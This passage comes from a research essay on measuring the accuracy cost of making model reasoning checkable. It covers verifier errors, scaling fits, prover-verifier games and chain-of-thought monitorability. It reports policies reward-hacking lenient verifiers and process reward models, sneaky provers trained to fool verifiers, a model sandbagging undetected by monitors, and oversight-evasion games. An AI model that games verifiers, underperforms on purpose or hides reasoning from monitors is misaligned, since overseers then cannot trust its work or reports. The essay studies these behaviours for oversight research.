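Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, the models learned to get close and then stopped improving. By about step 50 of 500, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models began their solutions with that word and levelled off below the result achieved with an exact verifier. When the word was "python", they wrote code and made up its output, and accuracy fell to almost nothing. The models could still write a correct solution after "Certainly", but the code and made-up output replaced the working.

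The verifier's error rate before training did not predict which of these would happen. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer mistakes before training but produced worse models, apparently because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Wrongful acceptances aren't always worse than wrongful rejections. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) injected random errors of both kinds into training on GSM8K, and Arunkumar and colleagues report that wrongful rejections did more damage there. A policy can't exploit random errors, so this doesn't conflict with the results on systematic faults. Because the effect of an error can depend on its kind, a dose-response experiment needs more than one kind. A sensible minimum is three verifiers. Two should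 have the same selection error, but one should wrongly accept a recognisable kind of flawed step and the other should wrongly reject a recognisable kind of sound step. The third should make random errors.

### Verifier size as a stand-in for strength

Most researchers don't have an exact verifier to weaken, and the easiest substitute is to train against verifiers of different sizes. Kirchner and colleagues did this in the OpenAI experiment, using verifiers whose pretraining compute ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount.

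| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Much the same course of training throughout |
| Equal | Accurate provers whose solutions were hard to follow |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to a question about a father's age (he is 45) rambled about useful notations and gave the answer as 385 dollars. With the largest, accuracy was good, but the solutions were no longer legible. A graph of accuracy against verifier size might therefore wrongly suggest that a strong verifier had removed the tax, when the policy had actually escaped the legibility constraint. The equal-sized verifier also failed to become harder to fool from one round to the next.

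Kirchner and colleagues suggest reasons for both failures. A very small verifier may be unable to check the work. A verifier that closely resembles the prover may be easier to deceive, since the sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes. They also can't rule out bad settings, since they had tuned for only one verifier size, a thousandth of the prover's. If poor tuning partly explains the results at both ends of the sweep, those results provide little evidence about either account.

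The middle of the range is slightly more informative. Between a thousandth and a sixtieth, the verifier's compute grew about sixteenfold, but the course of training barely changed. If verifier errors caused most of the tax, that increase should have brought some improvement. But size is only a rough guide to error, and the team compared the shapes of training curves and did not estimate the tax at each size.

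A second set of OpenAI runs points the other way. The team rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no separate check on correctness, and stopped each round once accuracy had collapsed. With larger verifiers, the prover reached a higher peak accuracy before the collapse. Because the policy depends entirely on the verifier's judgement, this setup is more sensitive to verifier errors than the main one. In a small and possibly flawed pilot, contractors did not get better at judging these solutions from round to round, so accuracy may have improved without a gain in legibility.

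The coding study by Plesner and colleagues shows more clearly that a larger verifier can recover lost performance. The team replaced the real tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests, so the larger judge cut the loss from about 20 points to about 3. With the smaller judge, the policy's real score peaked early and then fell while the score the judge gave it kept rising. There was only one training run per judge, and the judges verified outcomes, so the policy's reasoning didn't have to be legible. Still, the experiment shows that a weak learned verifier can cause a loss as large as the one at OpenAI without any legibility constraint.

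### When the scoring rule does the damage

Learned step verifiers can fail even worse. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies trained against process reward models on AIME problems earned rewards above 0.9 while answering fewer than 4% of the problems correctly. A legibility tax measured in such a run would be very large, but almost none of it would be evidence about whether correct reasoning can be legible.

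Better verifiers alone would not prevent every failure of this kind. In 2024, Gao, Xu and colleagues found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that policies could raise their total PRM reward by repeating simple, unnecessary steps. The PRM can be right to score a repeated step as correct, but adding up the scores rewards the policy for every extra step.

*Stop Summation* proposes judging a solution by its worst step instead. Its min-form credit assignment values a partial solution by the lowest step score still to come, rather than the sum of those scores. Adding the line "12 = 12" to the correct solution to Ana's problem raises the sum but leaves the minimum at 1. Attempt B, which went wrong at its second step, has a sum of 1 and a minimum of 0, and padding cannot raise that minimum.

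Training collapsed almost at once when the scores were summed. When the minimum score was used instead, PRM training matched the performance of training on verified answers in about 30% as many steps. Since the change was to the scoring rule, the losses it removed belong among the training artefacts in the equation for the tax, and were not a cost of legibility or a simple result of verifier error. A team that varied the verifier's strength but always summed the scores could find a large tax at every level and mistake it for evidence of the intrinsic account.

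Taking the minimum makes the policy more sensitive to an overly strict verifier, because a single wrongful rejection now decides the score of the whole solution. It also rewards writing fewer, larger steps, which give the verifier fewer chances to reject something but may be harder for a person to check. In *Stop Summation*, adding verified answers for a tenth of the training problems reduced hacking further, which suggests that taking the minimum had not eliminated it. An experimenter should choose the rule in advance and, if the budget allows, run the strongest and weakest verifiers under both rules.

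### What a stronger learned verifier has achieved

*DeepSeek-R1* said that model-based PRMs inevitably lead to reward hacking. By November 2025, DeepSeek had trained a policy to write mathematical proofs with a learned verifier as its reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes this verifier, which reads a proof in ordinary mathematical language, lists its flaws, and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier judges the whole argument, so it supervises the reasoning without scoring each step.

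A verifier trained only to predict the right score can cheat too, by giving a bad proof a low score for a flaw it has made up. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real, and made its judgement part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as assessed by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The policy also had to assess its own proofs honestly. As the policy improved and its mistakes became harder to find, DeepSeek used more computation to check each new proof many times, and retrained the verifier on the results.

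The finished system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition, with a large amount of computation at inference. A learned verifier of reasoning can evidently support training to this level without the collapse seen in the PRM experiments. This weakens any claim that hacking is unavoidable and fits the weak-verifier account.

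DeepSeek's result does not measure the legibility tax. DeepSeek did not train a matching model on final answers alone, and because the written argument is the result in a proof competition, the task has hardly any outcome-only version to compare against. The verifier also improved at the same time as the policy, data and compute, so it is unclear how much of the success came from lower verifier error. A dose-response experiment would save verifier checkpoints from several stages of training, freeze them, and train a fresh copy of the same policy against each.

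### Measure the errors on the trained policy's own work

However a team varies the verifier, it needs to know the verifier's error rate on the work the policy actually produced. An error rate measured on a standard benchmark, or on the policy's first attempts, may be far too low. In the work of Egashira and colleagues, the verifier that accepted near misses went from accepting some wrong answers to accepting nearly all of them within 50 steps. Plotting that run at its initial error rate would wrongly suggest that a low error rate causes severe damage.

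The audit by Arunkumar and colleagues predicted trouble before training began, but the researchers had included padded explanations, the trick the policy later learned, among its test cases. An audit can only detect the hacks its designers thought to include. It can also miss cases where the verifier rejects a sound but unfamiliar strategy, because these may not appear until a policy starts using that strategy.

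Comparing verifiers on their own policies' work has a different problem, which Plesner and colleagues note in their comparison of the two judges. Each judge had read a different set of programs, so a difference in precision might reflect the policies rather than the judges. Suppose a verifier always accepts 95% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If 80% of a policy's solutions are correct, 95% of the solutions the verifier accepts will be correct. If only 20% are correct, its precision falls to 54%, though the verifier hasn't changed.

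A team therefore needs two measurements. To compare the verifiers, it should have all of them score one shared set of solutions drawn from every arm. To place each arm on the dose-response curve, it should have that arm's verifier score pairs of solutions to the same problem, sampled from the arm's policy at regular points in training and especially at the end. An exact verifier or expert readers then decide which solution in each pair is better. With 200 independent pairs and a selection error near 10%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a verifier that stayed reliable from one that the policy has learned to fool.

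## Fit the gap against verifier strength and model scale

Once a team has measured the selection error and accuracy gap for each arm, it can plot the gap against the error and extend the curve to zero error. After long training, the gap at that point should be zero if weak verifiers fully explain the tax, and above zero if the tax is intrinsic. However, curves that fit the same points about equally well can give different gaps at zero error.

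### Two curves through the same four points

Suppose four process-supervised arms differ only in their verifiers' selection errors, and a team compares each of them with the same outcome-only arm. With invented data, two formulas describe the gaps, in percentage points:

| Selection error | Measured gap | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 0.20 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
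| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 0.05 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | No run | 1.85 | 1.0 |
| 0 | No run | 1.5 | 0 |

The straight line, 1.5 + 35 × error, passes through every data point, and the power law, about 28.9 × error^0.73, comes within half a point of each. At zero error, the line gives a tax of 1.5 points, but the power law gives none, because a power law of this form always passes through zero. A team that chooses the power law has therefore assumed the weak-verifier account before fitting anything.

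Real measurements are too noisy for the line's perfect fit to be a reason to prefer it over the power law. If both arms score about 70% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, each measured gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is four times the power law's largest error.

The intercept would be uncertain even if the line were the right formula. All four gaps are measured from the same outcome-only accuracy, so if that arm scores a point too high by luck, the whole line moves up by a point. With 1,319 problems per arm, the 95% interval for the intercept runs from about −2 to 5 points.

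A run with an exact verifier measures the endpoint directly. To tell 1.5 points from none at three standard errors, the team needs a standard error of 0.5 points. At 70% accuracy that takes

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.005² = 16,800

scored problems per arm, or about 17,000. This doesn't include variation between seeds. If that has a standard deviation of 1 point, eight seeds per arm would use up the whole 0.5-point allowance, even with unlimited test problems.

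A nearly exact verifier is a poor substitute for an exact one. At a selection error of 1%, the two curves are only 0.85 points apart, and separating them with the same confidence takes about 53,000 problems per arm. The power law is steepest near zero, so the last 1% of error accounts for a full point of the gap. Where no exact verifier exists, the team should report the range of intercepts from all the formulas that fit.

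Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran into this problem with real data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, then had each reward model pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. They plotted the improvement, as judged by the large model, against the number of comparisons M. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not separate them. Formulas based on √M and M fit much worse, explaining 80.3% and 57.1%. Curve fitting can therefore reject a badly wrong formula even when it can't choose between two similar ones.

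Aouad and colleagues' theory also shows why selection error makes a better horizontal axis than the amount of verifier training data. When comparisons are the bottleneck, the achievable improvement grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the improvement therefore means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. A tax plotted against verifier data could look level while it was still falling very slowly. They only selected or reweighted finished responses, though, and did not train a policy.

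### A template from reward-model overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) developed much of this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before Kirchner and colleagues measured the legibility tax. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao's team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, which they call overoptimisation.

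They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point using KL divergence, which expresses how much two probability distributions differ. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score followed

best of n samples: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation undoes it. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak gold score.

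In a legibility experiment, the gap for a given verifier therefore depends on how long the policy has trained against it, so the team should compare the arms at several points in training. KL divergence would be a bad way to match different training methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same gain.

Gao and colleagues reported that they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. They also left out two very small reward models that barely beat chance and did not fit the trend. They doubted that their formula for reinforcement learning holds at d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. A formula can fit the measured range well and still be wrong at the end of the curve, which is where the two accounts disagree.

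Gao and colleagues tried two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. If that held generally, it would be harder to explain a tax that grows with policy size by greater exploitation of the verifier. But two sizes are weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may break down once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

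### Ceiling effects and log-odds

A gap can shrink because the test has become too easy. Suppose a small outcome-only model scores 60% and a small checkable model scores 42%, while larger versions score 98% and 96%. The gap has fallen from 18 points to 2, but the larger checkable model still makes twice as many mistakes as the larger outcome-only model.

Log-odds correct for some of this compression. If a model is right with probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). The small models' log-odds are 0.41 and −0.32, a difference of 0.73. The large models' are 3.89 and 3.18, a difference of 0.71, so the tax is nearly the same at both sizes on this scale.

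Log-odds can mislead too. Suppose instead that the overseer can't check any solution to 2% of problems, that the outcome-only model solves all of these problems at every size, and that the two models otherwise perform equally. The gap is then always 2 percentage points, but in log-odds it grows from 0.08 when the outcome-only model scores 60% to 0.71 when it scores 98%, even though the constraint rules out the same problems at every size. Percentage points are the more natural scale if the constraint excludes a fixed set of problems, and log-odds if it makes every problem somewhat harder.

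The team should choose one scale for the fit in advance and report results on both. It can avoid most of the problem by using test questions on which both arms score between about 20% and 80%. A separate model should select those questions, because questions chosen because the outcome-only arm fails them would favour the other arm. Wrong answer keys also cap accuracy, so a perfect model scores 97% if 3% of the keys are wrong.

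Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used a log-odds scale to study how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. In their games, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. Each model received an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. The chance that the Guard wins depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

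A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by a public ranking of chatbots. They expected a flat stretch where models are too weak to play, then a straight slope, then another flat stretch once models have mastered the game. The ratings for a simple counting game followed this pattern. For other games, they used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, to decide whether the data justified adding a plateau to the fit. A team could use the same criterion to judge whether a legibility tax levels off, though it can't reveal a plateau that starts beyond the last data point.

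The slopes differed a lot between games. In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. In a game about hiding backdoors in code, the attackers improved faster, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Engels and colleagues also estimated how often the best chain of oversight would succeed, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one. Across a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimate was 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guesses gets 50%, but 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. A tax curve measured on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to the curve on another.

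### Vary policy size, verifier size and training compute together

A verifier's error rate depends on which policy's work it reads, so changing one model's size at a time would miss how the two sizes interact. A small grid could cross three policy sizes with three learned verifiers and an exact one. Adding an outcome-only arm for each policy size makes 15 arms, or 120 runs with eight seeds each. Including training compute as a third dimension takes little extra work if every run saves checkpoints at fixed intervals. The learning rate should then not depend on the planned length of the run, or a checkpoint halfway through won't be equivalent to a run that was meant to stop there.

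The following invented grid gives the gap in percentage points late in training. The last two columns are alternative results for the exact verifier:

| Policy | 1B verifier | 4B verifier | 16B verifier | Exact verifier, case A | Exact verifier, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4B | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 16B | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

With the learned verifiers, the gap depends only on the difference in capability between policy and verifier, measured here by the ratio of their sizes. The same nine numbers can give three different impressions. With a fixed 1B verifier, the gap grows from 4 to 11 points as the policy grows, which suggests that the legibility tax is larger for stronger models. With a fixed 16B policy, the gap shrinks as the verifier grows, which suggests that better verifiers will remove it. If a developer always uses a verifier the same size as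 the policy, the gap stays at 4 points however large the two models get, so it looks unavoidable.

The exact verifier separates these interpretations. In case A, verifier errors cause the whole tax, even though the tax never falls when a developer scales both models together. In case B, the largest policy loses 4 points with a verifier its own size, of which 3 come from the constraint and 1 from verifier errors.

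Without an exact verifier, the team can compare cells in which the verifier has the same selection error on the policy's own work. If the gap in these cells shrinks as the policy grows, that is evidence against the view that the legibility constraint reduces performance more as capability rises, provided that scores aren't limited by the test's ceiling and the larger policy's work is still legible. A constant gap is compatible with both accounts, since the same error rate could do the same damage at every size. A growing gap favours the intrinsic account, but only if the verifiers make similar kinds of mistakes and the learning gain isn't fading faster for larger policies.

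Tracking the gap as training compute increases helps identify a learning gain that fades. If the gap for one policy under an exact verifier is still widening at the last checkpoint, the run is too short to show where the gap will settle.

### Predict a larger run before training it

If you try many formulas, one will usually fit. A stricter test is to record each formula's prediction for the largest policy before training it. Gao and colleagues did this for best-of-n sampling, choosing their formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then testing it with up to 60,000.

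In case B, a team that had trained only the 1B and 4B policies would have seen gaps of 0 and 1 point with the exact verifier. A straight line fitted to those gaps against the logarithm of policy size predicts a gap of 2 points at 16B, and a formula with no legibility tax predicts 0. The actual gap of 3 points would count against both formulas, although the first correctly predicted that the tax would grow. The team would need intervals narrower than a point to distinguish these outcomes.

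The prediction also has to specify everything besides model size that might change. If the larger policy has a new architecture, different training data or a longer token limit, a failed prediction could be due to any of them.

### What OpenAI's monitorability results add

The nearest evidence from frontier models concerns monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. In one kind of test, the researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor that reads the chain of thought can tell that the hint changed the answer. The usual score multiplies the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

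A monitorability score measures how well someone can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, not the accuracy gap, which is how much accuracy the model gives up to be checkable. The two can change independently. A monitor might detect that a model used a hint without knowing whether its answer is right, and a model can become harder to monitor without any change in accuracy. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI tries not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. Its frontier models are therefore closer to the outcome-only arm of a legibility experiment, with no checkable counterpart for comparison.

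In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability rose early in two frontier reinforcement learning runs and did not materially fall afterwards. It cautioned that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently. Guan and colleagues later explained an apparent late drop on a test of whether a monitor notices a model underperforming on purpose. By that stage the model rarely did so, and the score mostly reflected random variation in its answers. When the researchers used some of the samples to choose the valid cases and the rest to score them, too few cases remained to report a result after about step 600. A team that fits tax curves could make the same mistake if it used the same samples to select problems and measure the gap.

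OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra inference compute and the small loss of capability that come with this swap. Because the swap is between models of different sizes, it doesn't show what either would lose if it had to satisfy a checker. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model was well off the trend.

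The training data may matter as much as scale. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards only for correct answers and format. In the first 300 steps, the best improvement in monitorability averaged between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the training data. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the highest score reached in that period. Over the next 500 steps, monitorability changed by a further −0.04 to 0.09. Training on instruction-following tasks helped most, and better performance did not reliably come with better monitorability. Doubling the maximum response length in maths training to 8,192 tokens raised performance slightly but lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. If an experimental grid changed the token limit along with model size, researchers could mistake this drop for an effect of scale.

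The trend at the frontier has since turned downwards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI notes that its concerns rest largely on such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. According to the system card, as quoted by The Stack, monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so shorter responses alone don't explain the drop.

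The drop from Sol to Astra doesn't isolate the effect of scale either. Architecture, training data, training methods and size may all have contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token. Even if scale were the main cause, the legibility tax could still be zero, because the constraint cost depends on the best checkable policy, not the one that outcome training finds.

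## Separate solving a problem from explaining the solution

A developer could look for a better checkable policy by building it from two models. The first learns only to solve problems and writes in whatever way works for it. The second rewrites each solution so that a weaker reader can check it, without changing the answer. If the explanations are checkable and the pair is as accurate as the first model alone, the developer can have a checkable write-up without losing accuracy.

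### The decoupled prover-verifier game

Kim and Lee built such a pair as a variation on OpenAI's game. Their solver was Llama-2-7b-chat, which they trained by reinforcement learning to give correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. They then had it write 16 solutions to each training problem and did not train it further. They used a second copy of Llama-2-7b-chat as the translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier.

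The game alternated between two phases for eight rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell translations with correct answers from translations with wrong ones. It saw translations from all the earlier rounds, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before.
2. The translator trained against that verifier in one of two roles. In the faithful role, it read the solver's solution and wrote a clear version with the same answer. In the sneaky role, it also saw the correct answer and had to write a convincing solution that ended in a different one.

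The translator made four attempts at a time, and the trainer rescaled the verifier's scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. An attempt received a reward of −2 if it broke its role or scored at or below average. An above-average attempt received its rescaled score, say 0.8, unless it faithfully translated a wrong answer from the solver, in which case it received −0.8. This penalty only partly discourages persuasive explanations of wrong answers, because an unconvincing one receives −2, which is worse. But the verifier's mistakes can no longer push the solver away from correct answers, because the solver has finished training.

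Kim and Lee also proved a theorem about the version of the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators respond as well as they can. An equilibrium exists exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts its translation whenever that answer is correct, and the verifier rejects every text with a wrong answer. The solver may get some problems wrong, unlike in OpenAI's version.

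The proof lets the translators write any text and the verifier be any function, including one powerful enough to judge answers without the explanation. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a small verifier or a person could check the answers. It also assumes that an attempt that keeps to its role always earns more than one that breaks it, but in the actual training both could earn −2.

### What the near-tie shows

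Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

Translation lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, which is a single problem, and the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. This result was almost guaranteed, because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The accuracy figure therefore mostly measures copying. Any harm from translation would show up as explanations that people can't check, and Kim and Lee did no human evaluation.

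In one of their samples, a librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. By the eighth round, the faithful translator worked out 3 × 42 = 126 and then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and answered 126. This is somewhat concerning because the working is the same in both, so readers can only tell which answer is right by doing the last step themselves.

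The gap of almost 35 points between the two games is also hard to interpret. The helpful prover's accuracy fell during training in the baseline game, as it did at OpenAI, but Kim and Lee had changed the training algorithm, the verifier's loss function and the models. They stopped the baseline after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. The baseline prover also wrote its proof without reasoning first, which they note may have lowered its accuracy. A useful control would be a single model that reasons privately and then writes a proof. If it also reached about 57%, private reasoning would explain the improvement, and a second model would be unnecessary.

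Llama 2 dates from 2023, and grade-school solutions are short enough for most translators to follow. A current model working on research-level problems would be a much harder test.

### A legible explanation may not be a legible way to solve the problem

In Kim and Lee's game, "faithful" means only that the answers match. A successful translation can therefore be evidence that the answer has a legible justification, but not that the solver could have worked legibly from the start.

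Suppose a model factors 8,051 into 83 and 97 through pages of unreadable text. To justify the answer, a translator needs to write little more than "83 × 97 = 8,051". That justification is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the model could have found the factors through a readable search with the same token budget. Process supervision acts on the search, so only evidence about whether the solver could have worked legibly is relevant to its legibility tax. The justification may be enough for a developer who only needs a checkable final write-up.

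A Lean translation of a proof can be valid even when the original is not, so checking the translation doesn't verify the original. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

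Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and uses a different series. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean version doesn't establish that the written proof is correct, not that the written proof is wrong.

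Experimenters can test whether a translator silently repairs proofs by planting errors in the source. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) changed single numbers, symbols or steps in written proofs. For instance, a solution of 2x + 3 = 17 might contain "2x = 16" instead of "2x = 14". A faithful translator should copy the mistake so that the checker can find it. Across 2,637 such edits, the seven systems tested mostly failed to copy the mistakes.

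*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It divides the whole text of a written proof into segments that each make one assertion. The formal version must preserve the meaning of every assertion and assumption, keep the assertions in order, and establish each cited result before the step that cites it. This approach exposed at least 52 gaps in the proofs in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. In blinded reviews, human readers preferred the resulting proofs to an earlier formalisation 2.89 times as often as the reverse. Mao and colleagues consider their conditions necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

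If a translation meets a standard like this, the solver's strategy was legible even though its wording wasn't. The team can then test whether the solver could have worked legibly from the start. It would fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the translations, continue training with the process constraint, and compare the result with the outcome-only arm.

Some evidence already suggests that models can work legibly without losing accuracy. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a model trained on logic problems with rewards for final answers alone. It reports that 94.6% of the steps in the model's correct solutions were true, and that in 89.4% of those solutions the earlier steps logically implied the answer. But a typical solution made about 50 assertions, so nearly three were false. An overseer who required every step to be valid would reject many of these solutions.

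Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, rewarded legibility directly. They gave a model extra reward when a verifier that read its reasoning reached the same answer with and without the question. The reasoning became clearer, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards. This is encouraging, but the model still earned reward for correct answers regardless of its reasoning, and the verifier can reach the same answer both times even if the reasoning skips steps.

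### Count the solutions that no translator can explain

A translation experiment is most informative when the solver's solutions are hard to read, which seems most likely on unfamiliar tasks. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) found that when the base model couldn't already do the task, outcome-only training moved models further from ordinary language than supervised fine-tuning did. They cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from reasoning considerably harmed performance, so at least some of that text is useful to the model.

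Sullivan and Koller also proved that limiting this drift limits the maximum reward. This doesn't prove the intrinsic account, because they measure drift over the reasoning and the answer together, relative to what humans would write. If humans answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model that reasons exactly as they do but is always right counts as having drifted infinitely far. Sullivan and Koller reply that new answers after the same reasoning imply that the reasoning has changed its meaning. But correct, readable reasoning that humans rarely write would also count as drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a practical level of reward requires.

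To estimate how much is really hard to explain, a team could collect an outcome-trained model's correct solutions and set aside those that the chosen overseer cannot reliably check. Several different translators would then make many attempts at each one within a fixed token limit. In an invented example with 1,000 problems:

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved correctly | 800 |
| Solved, but too hard for the overseer to check | 200 |
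| Still uncheckable after one translator | 50 |
| Still uncheckable after three translators | 20 |

The last 20 problems, or 2% of the test, are an upper estimate of how many of this solver's correct answers have no checkable explanation, because a better translator might explain some of them. The estimate applies only to this solver, overseer and token limit. Process supervision could still lose more than 20 correct answers, because the solver might need an unreadable search to find the 780 that do have checkable explanations.

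The estimate is only as reliable as the checking. If the checker accepts 1% of flawed explanations at random, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 flawed attempts at the same problem. So an exact checker or expert readers should confirm every success. They should also judge convincing explanations of wrong answers, because otherwise explanations could seem legible only because the checker or readers accept everything.

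Another control gives a translator the problem and the answer but not the solver's working. If it explains as many solutions as translators given the working, those translators probably invented their own arguments rather than translating the solver's.

Because human checking is expensive, the method in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* could serve as a first screen. It gives weaker models progressively longer portions of a reasoning trace and records how often they finish the problem correctly. Among 12 models, accuracy had only a weak negative correlation with this measure (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh on it, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was among the four most accurate. The screen can't replace the final test, because it measures whether weaker models can finish a problem rather than whether they can check a solution.

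### Check that the written steps affect the answer

In Kim and Lee's design, the solver gives its answer before the translation, so the translation cannot have helped to produce it. A single process-supervised model can end up in much the same position if it settles on an answer first, like a chess model that picks its move by pattern recognition, and then writes checkable steps to fit. A measured tax of zero would then be misleading, because the model never had to solve the problem through those steps. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training pressure on reasoning text can make it less informative about how a model reaches its decisions.

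An experimenter can look for this by interfering with the text and letting the model continue:

| Change | Expected result if the written steps matter | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a step | The answer changes to match | The model may notice the error and correct it |
| Cut the reasoning short | Accuracy falls | The model may be able to do without steps that it normally uses |
| Reword the steps | The answer stays the same if the model relies on their ordinary meaning | The model may also keep its answer because it ignores the steps |

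An experimenter can change "4 × 3 = 12" to "4 × 3 = 11" in the correct solution to Ana's problem. A model that relies on the step should then answer $9. Predicting the specific answer makes the test stronger, because an altered step can also change the answer by confusing the model.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used this idea on puzzles that required looking up two to six linked facts. When they edited a step in the text of a 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed to the predicted one 88.2% of the time. They then replaced the model's internal activations at that step with those from a run containing the altered fact, without changing the text. The answer changed as predicted 76.9% of the time. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the steps matter, perhaps because the model rereads the edited text and follows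 it. Some of the gap may come from the replacement method, since replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time. With a smaller model, replacing a step's activations worked 68.4% of the time on two-step puzzles and 29.7% on six-step ones.

Cutting a model's reasoning short shows when it has already settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) decoded two large models' final answers from their activations long before the text revealed them, especially on easy recall questions. The models showed more genuine reasoning on difficult science questions. Stopping early cut token use by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the difficult ones, with similar accuracy.

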